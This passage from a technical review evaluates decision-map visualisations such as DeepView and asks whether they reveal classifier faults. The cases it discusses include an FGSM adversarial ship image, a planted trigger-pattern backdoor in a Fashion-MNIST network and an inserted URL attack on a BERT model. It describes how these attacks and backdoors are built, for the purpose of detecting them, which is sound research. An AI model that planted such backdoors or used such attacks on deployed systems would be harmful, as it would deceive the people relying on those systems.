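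A related check measures the distance from each reconstructed input to the nearest training example. DeepView did well on this check because pixels near its dots corresponded to inputs near real data. On Fashion-MNIST, SDBM placed a group of dots on pixels whose reconstructed inputs were far from any training image. The colour under such a dot may be correct, but it shows the classifier's prediction for an input unlike the one the dot represents.

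### Scores for each class

A single percentage can also hide a class that is nearly missing from the map, so Watkin and colleagues adapted two standard measures to decision maps in their 2026 evaluation of ShapDBM. Map recall for ships is the share of images predicted as ships that lie in a ship zone. Map precision is the share of images in the ship zones that the model predicts as ships.

The ShapDBM map of CIFAR-4 has a recall of 0.94 for ships but a precision of only 0.33. These scores are close to those of a map coloured entirely as ship, which would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.25, because about a quarter of the images are ships. The map's overall agreement of 44.4% suggests that it is generally poor, while the two ship scores show that the ship zone covers dots that belong to other classes.

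Watkin and colleagues describe DeepView as the only method so far to tackle all ten classes of CIFAR-10, but they did not score it. Their figures are hard to compare with DeepView's. They measured agreement on the data used to fit the inverse projection, so the comparable DeepView figure would be 99.5%, not 83.3%. But DeepView's inverse projection has a separate reference point for each of its few hundred dots, while NNinv must learn one mapping for 24,000 images. A fair comparison would draw the same network with both methods and score them on the same held-out images.

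## What the pictures have shown about trained models

A decision map should help to show whether a class falls into several pieces, what happens to outliers, where classes overlap and whether a boundary is too complicated. *DeepView* contains two detailed readings of such maps that touch on all four questions. In both cases the researchers had planted a fault before they drew the map, so the readings show that a known fault can be seen on a map, which is an easier test than finding an unknown one.

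### The most tangled class

The first picture shows the ResNet-20 with 300 random test images from CIFAR-10. One class has an especially convoluted boundary, which Schulz and colleagues took as a sign that this class is difficult for the network. They checked this against the confusion matrix, which counts how often the network assigns each label to images of each class. The class had the lowest true positive rate, at 83.2%, compared with 91.7% for all classes together.

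The test set has 1,000 images per class, so the network misclassifies 168 from this class, about a fifth of its 830 errors. But the picture contains only about 30 images of the class, and the network probably gets about five of them wrong. A different sample of 300 images might give the boundary quite a different shape.

The match with the confusion matrix is also weak evidence, because even if tangled boundaries were unrelated to errors, the most tangled class would have a one in ten chance of being the hardest to classify. DeepView can also draw a complicated boundary for a model whose real boundary is flat, as it did for logistic regression. A better test would rank all ten classes by boundary length over several samples and compare the ranking with their error rates.

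It's also unclear which class this was. Schulz and colleagues call it only "orange", the colour they also give for cars. They may have confused two similar colours, because networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually do worst on cats and rather well on cars. The confusion matrix identifies the hardest class without a picture.

### A pocket around one ship

Schulz and colleagues also added an adversarial image of a ship to the 300 images. They made it from the sign of the network's gradient, a standard attack that changes every input number by the same small amount:

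$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\ell(x)\right).$$

Here $\ell$ is the network's error on the correct class, and the attacker uses the sign to decide whether to raise or lower each number to increase that error. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, for example, the attack moves a CIFAR-10 image a straight-line distance of 1.1, a fifth of the distance that brightening it by 0.1 does.

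The network classifies the adversarially altered ship as a car. In the picture, the altered ship lies in the small car pocket inside the ship zone. The researchers generated images at several positions there. Four of these look much alike, but the network labels them ship (100% certain), car (66%), car (100%) and ship (99%). According to an earlier version of the paper, the nearest car zone contains an image of a real car that resembles the altered ship in orientation, colour and background.

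DeepView would have drawn a pocket there in any case, so the pocket is not a discovery about the network. DeepView's inverse projection reproduces the fitted images almost exactly, so the pixel under the adversarial dot must have the car colour. The surrounding pixels represent blends of the adversarial image with its neighbours. Suppose the network predicts "car" whenever the adversarial image makes up at least 60% of a blend with one ordinary ship. With DeepView's formula and equal scales for the two dots, the pocket then reaches between 40% and 45% of the way to the ship's dot. If UMAP had placed the two dots twice as far apart, the pocket would be about twice as wide, even though the network had not changed.

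Two of the generated images are more interesting because they show errors that nobody planted. One, close to a bird zone, looks like a bird, but the network classifies it as a ship with 100% certainty. Another shows a ship below an intense blue area, and the network's top class is plane, at 43%. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the blue area caused this. Recolouring that area and running the network again would test this directly. Both images are blends, so the next step would be to look for real photographs with the same problem.

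The researchers drew the adversarial image with a larger symbol. Without that, a viewer would have had to find it among the other dots. At DeepView's nearest-neighbour consistency of 96.3%, about 11 of the 300 dots have a predicted class that differs from the majority of their neighbours. A car surrounded by ships should be one of these. Inspecting 11 images is much less work than inspecting 300, though a program could list them without drawing anything. A viewer also can't tell an attack from an ordinary mistake in the picture, and the network makes about 25 ordinary mistakes in a sample of this size.

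### Bags among the trousers

For the second reading, Schulz and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern. They added a small pattern to some Fashion-MNIST training images of bags and relabelled them as trousers. The trained network still classified 90% of the clean test images correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

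They then drew 600 test images, 20 of which carried the pattern. Different kinds of shoes formed a group, and T-shirts overlapped with shirts, which are reasonable confusions because the items look alike. Some of the trousers also lay next to the bags, which the researchers had not expected.

DeepView's distance explains why the patterned bags landed on the side of the trouser zone that faces the bags. A bag with the pattern still looks like a bag, but the network classifies it as trousers. Suppose that its input distance is 0.8 from a clean bag and 1.3 from a pair of trousers. Crossing the boundary to the clean bag adds a total of 0.97 before weighting, and going to the trousers adds nothing. With a mixing weight of 0.65 on the input distance, the combined distance is 0.86 to the clean bag and 0.85 to the trousers, so the patterned bag is about equally close to both.

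The researchers generated images at six positions from the trousers to the bags:

| Position | What the image shows | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary trousers | Trousers, 100% |
| 2 and 3 | Bags with a pattern in the top right corner | Trousers, 100% |
| 4 | Towards the clean bags | Bag, 76% |
| 5 | Towards the clean bags | Bag, 100% |

The network was also 100% certain of trousers at position 1. The attack is visible in the images at positions 2 and 3, where a person sees a bag and can also see what the network is reacting to. This is a better result than the car pocket because the picture helped trace an odd arrangement to a specific cause.

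The conditions were favourable, however. About 58 of the 600 images would have been real trousers, so the 20 patterned bags made up roughly a quarter of the images the network was likely to classify as trousers. An attacker would not normally put such images into a clean test set. If the analyst sampled the training data instead, and one image in a thousand carried the pattern, a sample of 600 would have a 55% chance of containing no patterned images.

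DeepView generates each image as a pixel-by-pixel weighted sum of the fitted images, so it cannot produce a pattern that is missing from the sample. If a corner is black in all 600 images, it is also black in every generated image, and the picture will show no sign of the backdoor.

Trousers could also lie next to bags without a backdoor. UMAP has to place ten classes in a plane, so some unrelated classes will be neighbours. Some bags may also have the wrong label by accident. To check for a backdoor, an analyst can first look at the original images under the suspicious dots. If they share a pattern, the next step is to paste it onto clean shirts and shoes and run the network. With a backdoor, the network would classify most of these as trousers, and it would classify most of the 20 bags as bags once the pattern was erased. Schulz and colleagues did not need this test because they had made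 the pattern.

*Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* lists "detecting backdoor attacks" among the applications of decision maps, citing *DeepView*. The evidence for this application is a demonstration on a planted attack.

### Telling a real island from an artefact

An isolated patch of colour can come from the model or from the drawing. Besides the three explanations that Rodrigues and colleagues give for the islands on their maps, the inverse projection can create a patch, and overfitting to a stray training example can put a real one into the model. Each explanation predicts a different result when someone goes back to the network:

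| Explanation | Check | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The projection misplaced a dot | Compare the dot's neighbours in the picture and in the data | Few neighbours in common |
| The inverse projection created the island | Run the network on real images from that area, and on small variations of them | The island's class does not appear |
| The model has a real pocket | Make small random changes to a real image in the island | The prediction usually stays the same |
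| The model overfitted to a stray example | Retrain several times without that example | The island usually disappears |

For the first check, Rodrigues and colleagues count the neighbours a point has in both the picture and the data, then divide by the number it has in either. If a point has ten neighbours in each and six are the same, the score is 6/14, or 0.43. They use straight-line distance to find neighbours in the data. For a DeepView picture, DeepView's own distance is better, because the layout is meant to depart from straight-line neighbours.

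The third check needs no picture, so the drawing cannot bias it. It can be used alongside a bisection search like the one in DeepVisualInsight. Rodrigues and colleagues use such a search to estimate distances to the boundary. Halving the line between two inputs five times locates the change of class to within 1/32 of the line's length. Repeating the search from one image towards several neighbours would show how far a pocket extends in the input space.

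The network classifies the adversarial image as a car, so neither a misplaced dot nor the inverse projection can explain the centre of the car pocket. The network cannot have memorised the image either, because the researchers made it after training. The pocket's true width is still unknown. If most small random changes to the image turned the prediction back to ship, the pocket would be very narrow, and the blending would have enlarged it.

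Overfitting is harder to diagnose from these two pictures because they show test images. In the toy example that introduces *DeepView*, the orange island surrounds the stray point that caused it. If an island surrounds a test image, an analyst would have to look for the cause among the nearest training images, which may not be in the picture.

Redrawing the picture with different settings is an easy first check on whether an island is an artefact. Schulz and colleagues' software lets the user change the random seed, the mixing weight, the number of neighbours and the number of pieces in each line. An island that disappears when only the seed changes probably came from the layout, but one that remains may still be an artefact, because every version blends the fitted images in the same way. The user can also change the inverse projection, which makes the test stricter.

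Readers should also be more suspicious of a map that scores poorly. On CIFAR-10, the background was wrong for about one held-out image in six. The earlier version of *DeepView* also mapped AlexNet, an older network for ImageNet photographs. Held-out agreement was only 54.4%, so small islands in that picture would be very weak evidence about the network.

Islands can still help a reader find many of a model's errors. On Fashion-MNIST, Rodrigues and colleagues found that most misclassified images lay on or near small islands. This is partly because a misclassified image surrounded by correctly classified ones often creates an island itself.

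Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, add some of these checks to the map itself. For every pixel, their tool shows how far the reconstructed input is from the nearest decision boundary and from the training data. On MNIST, some whole regions were close to a boundary even though the network was highly confident there. The researchers added ten mislabelled examples from one such region to the 5,000 training images and retrained the network. The zones changed visibly, as they did with a second region. This intervention is stronger evidence than the map's appearance alone. Adding ten mislabelled examples from a region far from any boundary would show whether closeness to the boundary made the difference.

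### From images to sentences

Roberts and colleagues used DeepView to look for an attack on a BERT model they had trained on several language tasks at once. The attack adds a random web address to a negative film review, which leaves the meaning unchanged but can alter the prediction. They mixed one such sentence with 5,000 ordinary ones and plotted them all.

They looked for pale areas, where the model is uncertain, and chose the largest. They read its sentences one by one, starting from the palest side, and the fifth was the attack. Five sentences picked at random would include the attack about once in a thousand attempts. They also found an ordinary sentence with typing errors, which nobody had planted.

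The researchers knew there was exactly one attack to find, and they report a single search. They didn't compare it with the simpler method of sorting the sentences by the model's certainty and reading the least certain first, so we can't tell how much the picture helped. Searching the pale areas would also miss a successful attack if the model was confident in its answer. The network was 100% certain about part of the car pocket and about the bags with the pattern, so this kind of search would have missed both.

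This picture also gives little information about discriminative distance. Roberts and colleagues set the mixing weight to 1, as they did for their other fine-tuned models, so the picture is in effect an ordinary UMAP plot with a decision map behind it.

Their second example is more convincing. The same BERT model had an accuracy of 0.76 on the RTE task, compared with 0.68 for a version trained on RTE alone. To find out why, they trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to tell which task a sentence came from, and visualised that classifier. Most tasks had separate zones, but RTE partly overlapped with MNLI. A confusion matrix confirmed that the classifier mixed up these two tasks most often.

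From the picture, Roberts and colleagues guessed that training on MNLI helps with RTE. To test this, they took a BERT model trained only on MNLI, froze it and trained a new final layer for RTE. Accuracy was again 0.76, which supported the guess. The guess was not difficult, since both tasks involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the confusion matrix would have suggested it too, but nobody had deliberately set up this result in advance.

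Models can also be compared by counting how often two pictures give a sentence the same neighbours. In one comparison, two versions of BERT trained on film reviews, one of them alongside other tasks, shared about half of their close neighbours. BERT without this training shared almost none with either when the picture ignored the classifier. The comparison gave similar results on the original representations, which is reassuring about the pictures but also means that models can be compared this way without them.

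A conference version of the paper appeared in 2026 and seems to be the only recent published application of DeepView. Other recent work uses different decision maps, such as Wang's 2025 map of mineral deposits and a 2026 ShapDBM picture that shows house numbers split by brightness.

### Readers who do not know the fault

No published study appears to have tested whether people who do not know what is wrong with a model can find the fault using DeepView pictures. In all the examples above, the people who read the picture had also built the experiment. In the 2015 example of the broken tube, the picture could at least be checked against a known three-dimensional shape, which is not possible with photographs.

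*Human-in-the-loop* (Benato, Grosu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing decision maps with users. Two people used maps to improve labels, first for handwritten digits and then for microscope images of intestinal parasites. A program had guessed most of the labels from the 1% that were known. In up to five rounds of at most three minutes each, the users selected and relabelled groups of dots, and the tool then retrained the classifier. The researchers report a significant gain in performance.

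The maps came from other methods, and one of the two users had helped build the tool. The users were correcting labels rather than looking for an unknown fault in a finished model. The tool also showed the accuracy after each round and let them undo any round that lowered it, so trial and error may explain part of the gain. Benato and colleagues measured this accuracy against the assigned labels, not the true ones. Relabelling could therefore raise the score by making the labels easier to predict, even if some were wrong.

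Controlled experiments on another kind of tool come closer to testing whether users can find a classifier's faults. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether its system helps users detect the concepts behind a classifier's errors, such as a grass background that the classifier associates with dogs. The system lets users compare misclassified images and mark suspicious parts, but it does not draw a decision map.

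A controlled experiment could also test DeepView by giving some participants its pictures and others a confusion matrix and a list of the images whose predictions differ from those of their neighbours. A reader who expects a fault can find a suspicious island in almost any map, so the experiment should include some networks with no planted fault and count false alarms as well as discoveries.

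## What a two-dimensional picture leaves out

Even a reader with no expectations can only find faults that appear in the picture. The layout of the dots cannot preserve all the distances between the classes, and the background covers only a thin slice of the input space.

### Ten classes on a flat page

Suppose a model is certain that one image shows a ship and another shows a car. Their class probabilities lie at two different corners on the sphere where Fisher length equals ordinary length, and the shortest arc between those corners has length 2 arccos 0 = π. If the model is only 99% sure of each image and gives the remaining 1% to the other class, the arc is 2.74. The Fisher distance between the images can be longer than the arc but never shorter, so two images that the model confidently puts in different classes are at least about π apart.

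The distance matches the arc if some path between the images moves steadily from one class to the other without involving a third. If every path from the birds to the cars passed through the ships, the distance would be 2π. If the model can instead switch directly between any two classes, and each class forms one connected zone in which the model is confident, distances within a class are close to zero and distances between classes are close to π. Ten classes then behave like ten equidistant points.

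A short calculation shows how much room these points need. Put one of them at the origin and let $v_1,\dots,v_9$ be the arrows to the other nine. Each arrow has length π, and so does the difference between any two of them, which gives

$$v_i\cdot v_i = \pi^2, \qquad v_i\cdot v_j = \frac{\pi^2}{2}.$$

The 9 by 9 matrix of these products has eigenvalues π²/2 and 5π². Neither is zero, so the nine arrows are linearly independent, and ten equidistant classes need nine dimensions. Nine is also the highest rank the Fisher matrix can have for ten classes. A plane can hold at most three equidistant points, and three-dimensional space at most four.

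The distortion is already noticeable with four classes. Any four points in a plane include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the largest distance is at least 1.41 times the smallest. The best layout is a square, where classes at opposite corners look 41% further apart than classes at adjacent corners.

Adding a third dimension helps little. Ten equidistant points span nine dimensions and vary equally in each, so PCA keeps 22% of their variance (two ninths) in two dimensions and 33% (three ninths) in three.

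A flat map also limits how many pairs of classes can share a border. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but if each class occupies one connected area, at most 24 of them can do so. At least 21 pairs therefore have no border in the picture, even if the model can switch directly between them. A three-dimensional map could give every pair a border, but a reader would have to look inside a block of colour to see the borders.

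Some classes therefore end up side by side for reasons unrelated to the model. If all the classes were equally far apart, swapping two clusters would leave the layout just as good, and the random seed could decide which classes became neighbours. In DeepView, a direct crossing between two confident classes adds the same amount to the distance whichever classes they are, so the input distance breaks such ties. Two neighbouring clusters may contain images with similar pixel values even if the model never confuses them. Images that the model is unsure about are better evidence of a connection, because they lie between two classes.

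Blumberg, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MultiInv*, call two points false neighbours if they are close in the picture but far apart in the data, and missing neighbours if the reverse is true. Standard scores measure both errors, but only as an average over the whole picture. One data set in *MultiInv* is a pair of rings linked like a chain. The rings never touch, but they cross in a picture made by multidimensional scaling. The decision map was wrong near the crossing, yet the scores for false and missing neighbours were 0.99 and 1, where 1 is perfect.

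Other checks work point by point. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) approximates the projection around each point with a linear map to measure how much it stretches or shrinks that neighbourhood. A linear map to the plane responds to only two directions of the input space. For a CIFAR-10 image, small changes in the other 3,070 directions would leave the dot where it is. The background there can show the prediction for only one of these possible images.

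### A surface through the input space

With two measurements per turtle, a picture can cover the whole input space. If the classifier also used shell height, the input space would be like a room, and a decision map would show only the predictions along a single sheet hanging in it.

Wang and Telea tested in 2024 whether real decision maps behave this way. They used three measurements of each of 100 iris flowers, from two species that no flat boundary separates perfectly, to train six classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. To find the true decision zones, they ran each classifier at 150 × 150 × 150 positions (about 3.4 million). They then made maps with three methods (decision boundary maps, SDBM and DeepView) and plotted the input that each pixel represents in the same three-dimensional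 space.

In every case these inputs formed a surface that ran through the data and crossed the true boundary roughly at right angles, so each map showed only a cut through the boundary.

For data with more dimensions, the researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension. They took each point's 120 nearest neighbours, applied PCA to this group and counted the directions needed to explain more than 95% of the variance. For example, if the directions explained 60%, 30%, 6% and 4% of the variance, the dimension would be 3. They used five data sets of 5,000 points each and measured the dimension before and after projecting the data and mapping it back to the original space.

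| Data set | Numbers per input | Original data | Decision boundary maps | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten artificial clusters | 10 | 9.67 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| Ten artificial clusters | 30 | 26.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Ten artificial clusters | 100 | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| HAR (smartphone sensors) | 561 | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

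They also measured the dimension at each of the 250,000 pixels of every map. It was exactly 2 almost everywhere for decision boundary maps and SDBM. For DeepView it averaged 2.20, but it rose as high as 9 near the dots for HAR and fell to 1 in some areas far from any dot. When the researchers redrew small areas with high values at a much finer resolution, the dimension there was close to 2. DeepView's surface bends so sharply near the dots that, at the normal resolution, 120 neighbouring pixels can cover several folds.

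The folds probably also explain why DeepView's measured dimension is 6.02 on the reconstructed digits but only about 2 on the pixels. The 5,000 dots are much further apart than the pixels, so each group of 120 dots spans a larger and more folded part of the surface. The 6.02 also shows that DeepView did not reproduce the digits exactly, since exact copies would have the same dimension as the originals. Its near-perfect agreement at fitted points came from pictures with a few hundred images.

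The figures for the original data are less certain. The estimate for the clusters with 100 dimensions was only 66, and earlier studies put MNIST between 13 and 33, well below 53.33. The size of the gap therefore depends on how dimension is estimated, but even 13 is more than twice DeepView's 6.02.

A two-dimensional surface is more likely to miss a decision zone when the model has more inputs. Suppose a zone covers a tenth of the range of each input. With three inputs, a flat sheet placed at random and parallel to two of the axes hits the zone one time in ten. With ten inputs, the sheet has to be in the right tenth for eight of them, and the chance is one in a hundred million. Decision maps are not placed at random, so they usually show zones that contain data. But if a map shows no small pockets between the data points, that is almost no evidence that the model has none.

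### A decision tree with two separate zones

A two-dimensional map can hide part of a classifier's structure. In the iris experiment, one of the decision tree's two classes occupies two separate blocks of the input space. The decision boundary map showed both blocks as separate zones, but SDBM and DeepView did not. When Wang and Telea repeated the test in 2025 with six kinds of map, none showed both. One of the six was again a decision boundary map, but it used multidimensional scaling instead of UMAP as its projection, and this change, which had nothing to do with the tree, made the second zone disappear.

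A continuous map can show that two inputs are connected by a path of inputs with the same predicted class, but it cannot show that they are separate. If the surface is continuous, a line across the map corresponds to a path through the input space. Two pixels in the same coloured area are therefore connected in this way, provided that the map doesn't skip a narrow zone between neighbouring pixels. Areas that are separate on the map may still be connected outside the surface, just as a horseshoe passing through a sheet of paper leaves two holes although it is a single piece of metal. For example, the car pocket in DeepView's ship zone could be joined to the main car zone by inputs that are not on the surface.

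The size of a zone on the map is just as hard to interpret. The surface may cut a long, thin zone lengthwise or across, so the same zone can fill a large part of the map or only a few pixels. The inverse projection also stretches some parts of the surface more than others.

Distances to a boundary are also unreliable, as Wang warns, and tend to make inputs look safer than they are. An input that looks far from the boundary can be close to it, because the shortest path to it may leave the surface. For example, the turtle measuring 130 by 100 millimetres is 7.1 millimetres from the boundary, but the distance is 10 millimetres in a picture that shows only shells 100 millimetres wide.

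The difference can be much larger for images. If a linear classifier weights all 784 pixels of a digit equally, reaching the boundary by changing only two pixels takes a change about 20 times as large as one spread over the whole image. This is an extreme case. A surface that crosses the boundary at right angles, as the iris surfaces nearly did, contains the shortest path to it. But where ten classes meet, the shortest paths to the different boundaries can point in up to nine independent directions, and a surface contains only two.

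### Did anyone need to measure this?

Wang and Telea raise the objection that their result is obvious, because an inverse projection takes two coordinates and returns an input that changes smoothly with them, so it must produce a surface. They reply that two coordinates do not guarantee a surface. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano described a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, and similar constructions can fill spaces of higher dimension. A mapping from the plane could therefore, in principle, cover the whole input space.

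They also concede that existing inverse projections do not behave like Peano's curve, because these methods combine mappings that are smooth almost everywhere. The objection is therefore correct for these methods, and the dimension of 2 was not in doubt. The experiments were still useful because they showed how strongly each surface bends and where it runs relative to the data, which cannot be learned from the definition.

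A space-filling map would not solve the problem in practice either. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels can show at most 250,000 inputs. Spread evenly over ten dimensions, these inputs would take fewer than four values per axis. Neighbouring pixels would represent inputs more than a quarter of an axis's range apart, and the picture would not show the classifier's output between those inputs.

### Close to the data or further away

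DeepView's surface passes close to the data points and connects them, so its background mostly shows how the model behaves near and between known examples. The surfaces of decision boundary maps and SDBM are smoother and lie further from many of the points, so they show more of how the model extrapolates. Wang and Telea see advantages in both but point out that none of the methods is designed to keep its surface near the true decision boundaries, where the predictions are most worth studying. DeepVisualInsight, which they did not test, partly addresses this by adding boundary examples to the data it fits.

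DeepView's surface also changes with the classifier. If a pocket appears in one model's picture and not in another's, the models may differ, or the two surfaces may pass through different parts of the input space. An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the inputs behind the first picture and running the second model on them. The layout then follows only the first model, but any difference in colour comes from the models.

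A surface close to the data seems the better choice for someone who wants to know how a network treats ordinary photographs, but its weakness is that it folds. Wang and Telea (2025) found that DeepView's surface consists of nearly flat facets separated by sharp creases, which run from dot to dot like the lines of a triangular mesh. These creases could explain why DeepView drew a complicated boundary for logistic regression.

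### Six inverse projections

The 2025 study added the inverse projections iLAMP, RBF and iMDS (an early version of MultiInv) to the comparison. Wang and Telea also changed how they measured dimension, because the old rule gave absurd results for iLAMP. Two directions could account for 85% of the variance, while reaching 95% took more than 500 others. They instead counted every direction with at least 1% of the variance. By this measure, the MNIST digits have a dimension of 20.04, DeepView's reconstructions have 7.60, and its pixels average 2.49 over all the data sets. These figures are not comparable with those from 2024, but the gap remains.

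The additional methods recovered less than their scores suggest:

- RBF returns the fitted data points exactly, so the dimension is as high as that of the data close to the dots. Between them it is 2.
- iLAMP also returns the data exactly and reaches more of the space than the others, but only by breaking the surface into disconnected triangles. At a finer resolution the dimension is again almost 2, except right next to the dots.
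- iMDS has a high dimension everywhere, but this comes from noise. Its reconstructed digits were unrecognisable.

The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between smoothness and accuracy at the data points. They recommend the smoother methods, including RBF, over DeepView and iLAMP because their maps are easier to interpret. This recommendation is reasonable for the classifiers they drew in three dimensions, several of which had smooth boundaries. It is less convincing for a deep network whose boundary may itself be complicated, since a smooth surface could miss it. The study used only two real data sets, and the researchers say that a stronger ranking would require testing the maps in actual use.

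In a further test, the inverse projections behind decision boundary maps and SDBM were given up to 25 coordinates instead of two. The reconstruction error fell, but the dimension of the reconstructed data stopped rising at around 10 to 20 coordinates for decision boundary maps and about 5 for SDBM, in many cases well below the dimension of the original data. The loss is therefore not due only to the restriction to two dimensions, because the inverse projections also fail to use all the information they receive.

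### Finding an input from its distances

MultiInv replaces the usual interpolation with geometry. It assumes that distances in the picture equal distances in the data, which makes it suitable for multidimensional scaling and PCA but not for t-SNE or UMAP. To find the input $x$ behind a position $y$, the method measures the distance $d_i$ from $y$ to several dots $y_i$ and looks for the input with the same distances to the data points $x_i$. Satellite navigation finds a position from distances in a similar way. Each distance gives an equation $\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2=d_i^2$, and subtracting the first equation from the others removes the squares of the unknowns:

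$$2\,(x_i-x_1)\cdot x = \lVert x_i\rVert^2-\lVert x_1\rVert^2+d_1^2-d_i^2.$$

With $n$ numbers per input, $n+1$ reference points give $n$ linear equations, enough to determine $x$. A CIFAR-10 image would need 3,073 reference images.

Blumberg and colleagues found that using the nearest or furthest dots as reference points often gave enormous errors, probably because some of those points lay almost on a line or had badly distorted distances. Choosing reference points at random repeatedly and taking the most central result worked much better.

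On iris data with four measurements, where two dimensions account for 95% of the variance, MultiInv's average squared error on test data was 0.004, about the same as the other methods'. On coal-mine seismic data with 24 measurements, plotted using multidimensional scaling, its lowest error was 7.6, compared with 0.009 for RBF. MultiInv also did much worse on bank data with 63 measurements.

MultiInv has the advantage that a user can follow how it arrives at each input, but it does not recover any of the missing dimensions. Since $d_i^2=\lVert y-y_i\rVert^2$, the term $\lVert y\rVert^2$ cancels in $d_1^2-d_i^2$, and what remains changes linearly with $y$. With a fixed set of reference points, the inputs it produces therefore lie exactly on a plane in the input space. Choosing new points at random for each pixel scatters the inputs around that plane, which matches the 2025 finding that the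 inputs behind an iMDS map form a plane with a lot of noise.

One benefit of a flat plane is that it intersects a flat boundary in a straight line. Of the six methods, only iMDS produced a map that captured the flat boundary of logistic regression well.

### Moving the surface

LCIP lets the user move the surface by changing the 16 extra numbers $z(y)$ that its inverse projection $D$ receives along with a position $y$. The user picks a position $y_s$ in the picture and a data point as a target, and the method shifts the extra numbers towards the target's own numbers $z_t$:

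$$x = D\left(y,\; z(y)+\alpha\,e^{-\lVert y-y_s\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,\big(z_t-z(y_s)\big)\right).$$

A slider sets $\alpha$. At zero the surface stays in its original position, positive values pull it towards the target, and negative values push it away. The width $\sigma$ determines how much of the surface moves.

In their three-dimensional example with six classes, Wang and colleagues pulled the surface towards a target with $\alpha=0.9$ and pushed it away with $\alpha=-0.8$. The resulting maps showed the classifier's predictions in parts of the space that the original map had missed, but each map still covered only a single surface within that space.

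The inputs had a dimension of about 2 without any control. When the researchers combined 50 positions of the surface for a single target, the dimension was about 3. More targets can add more directions, but the inverse projection receives only 18 numbers, so the set of its outputs has at most 18 dimensions. That could be enough for data like the MNIST digits if the lower estimates of their dimension are right.

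LCIP can recover individual differences that the layout has dropped, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot easily tell in advance what the extra numbers will control, and that the method cannot go beyond combinations of its training data. For instance, it could make one dog smile like another but generally failed to make a cat stick out its tongue. Their 15-person user study tested image editing, not decision maps, so there is no evidence yet that moving the surface helps people find faults in a real image classifier.

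The method works with any projection, although the researchers used it only with t-SNE and UMAP. If it were fitted to a DeepView layout, the extra numbers would have to encode both the class differences that did not fit in two dimensions and the differences that the classifier ignores. Changing those numbers could then show some of the class borders that a two-dimensional map has to leave out.

LCIP can also show which parts of a background are arbitrary. Wang and colleagues used each of 5,000 data points as a target and measured how much the reconstructed input changed at every pixel. For the smartphone data and a set of animal faces, the input changed least near the dots and most in the gaps between them, but they found no such pattern for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. An analyst could run the classifier on all these reconstructions and colour each pixel by how often the prediction stays the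 same. Where the prediction often changes, the colour on an ordinary map depends on which surface the method uses.
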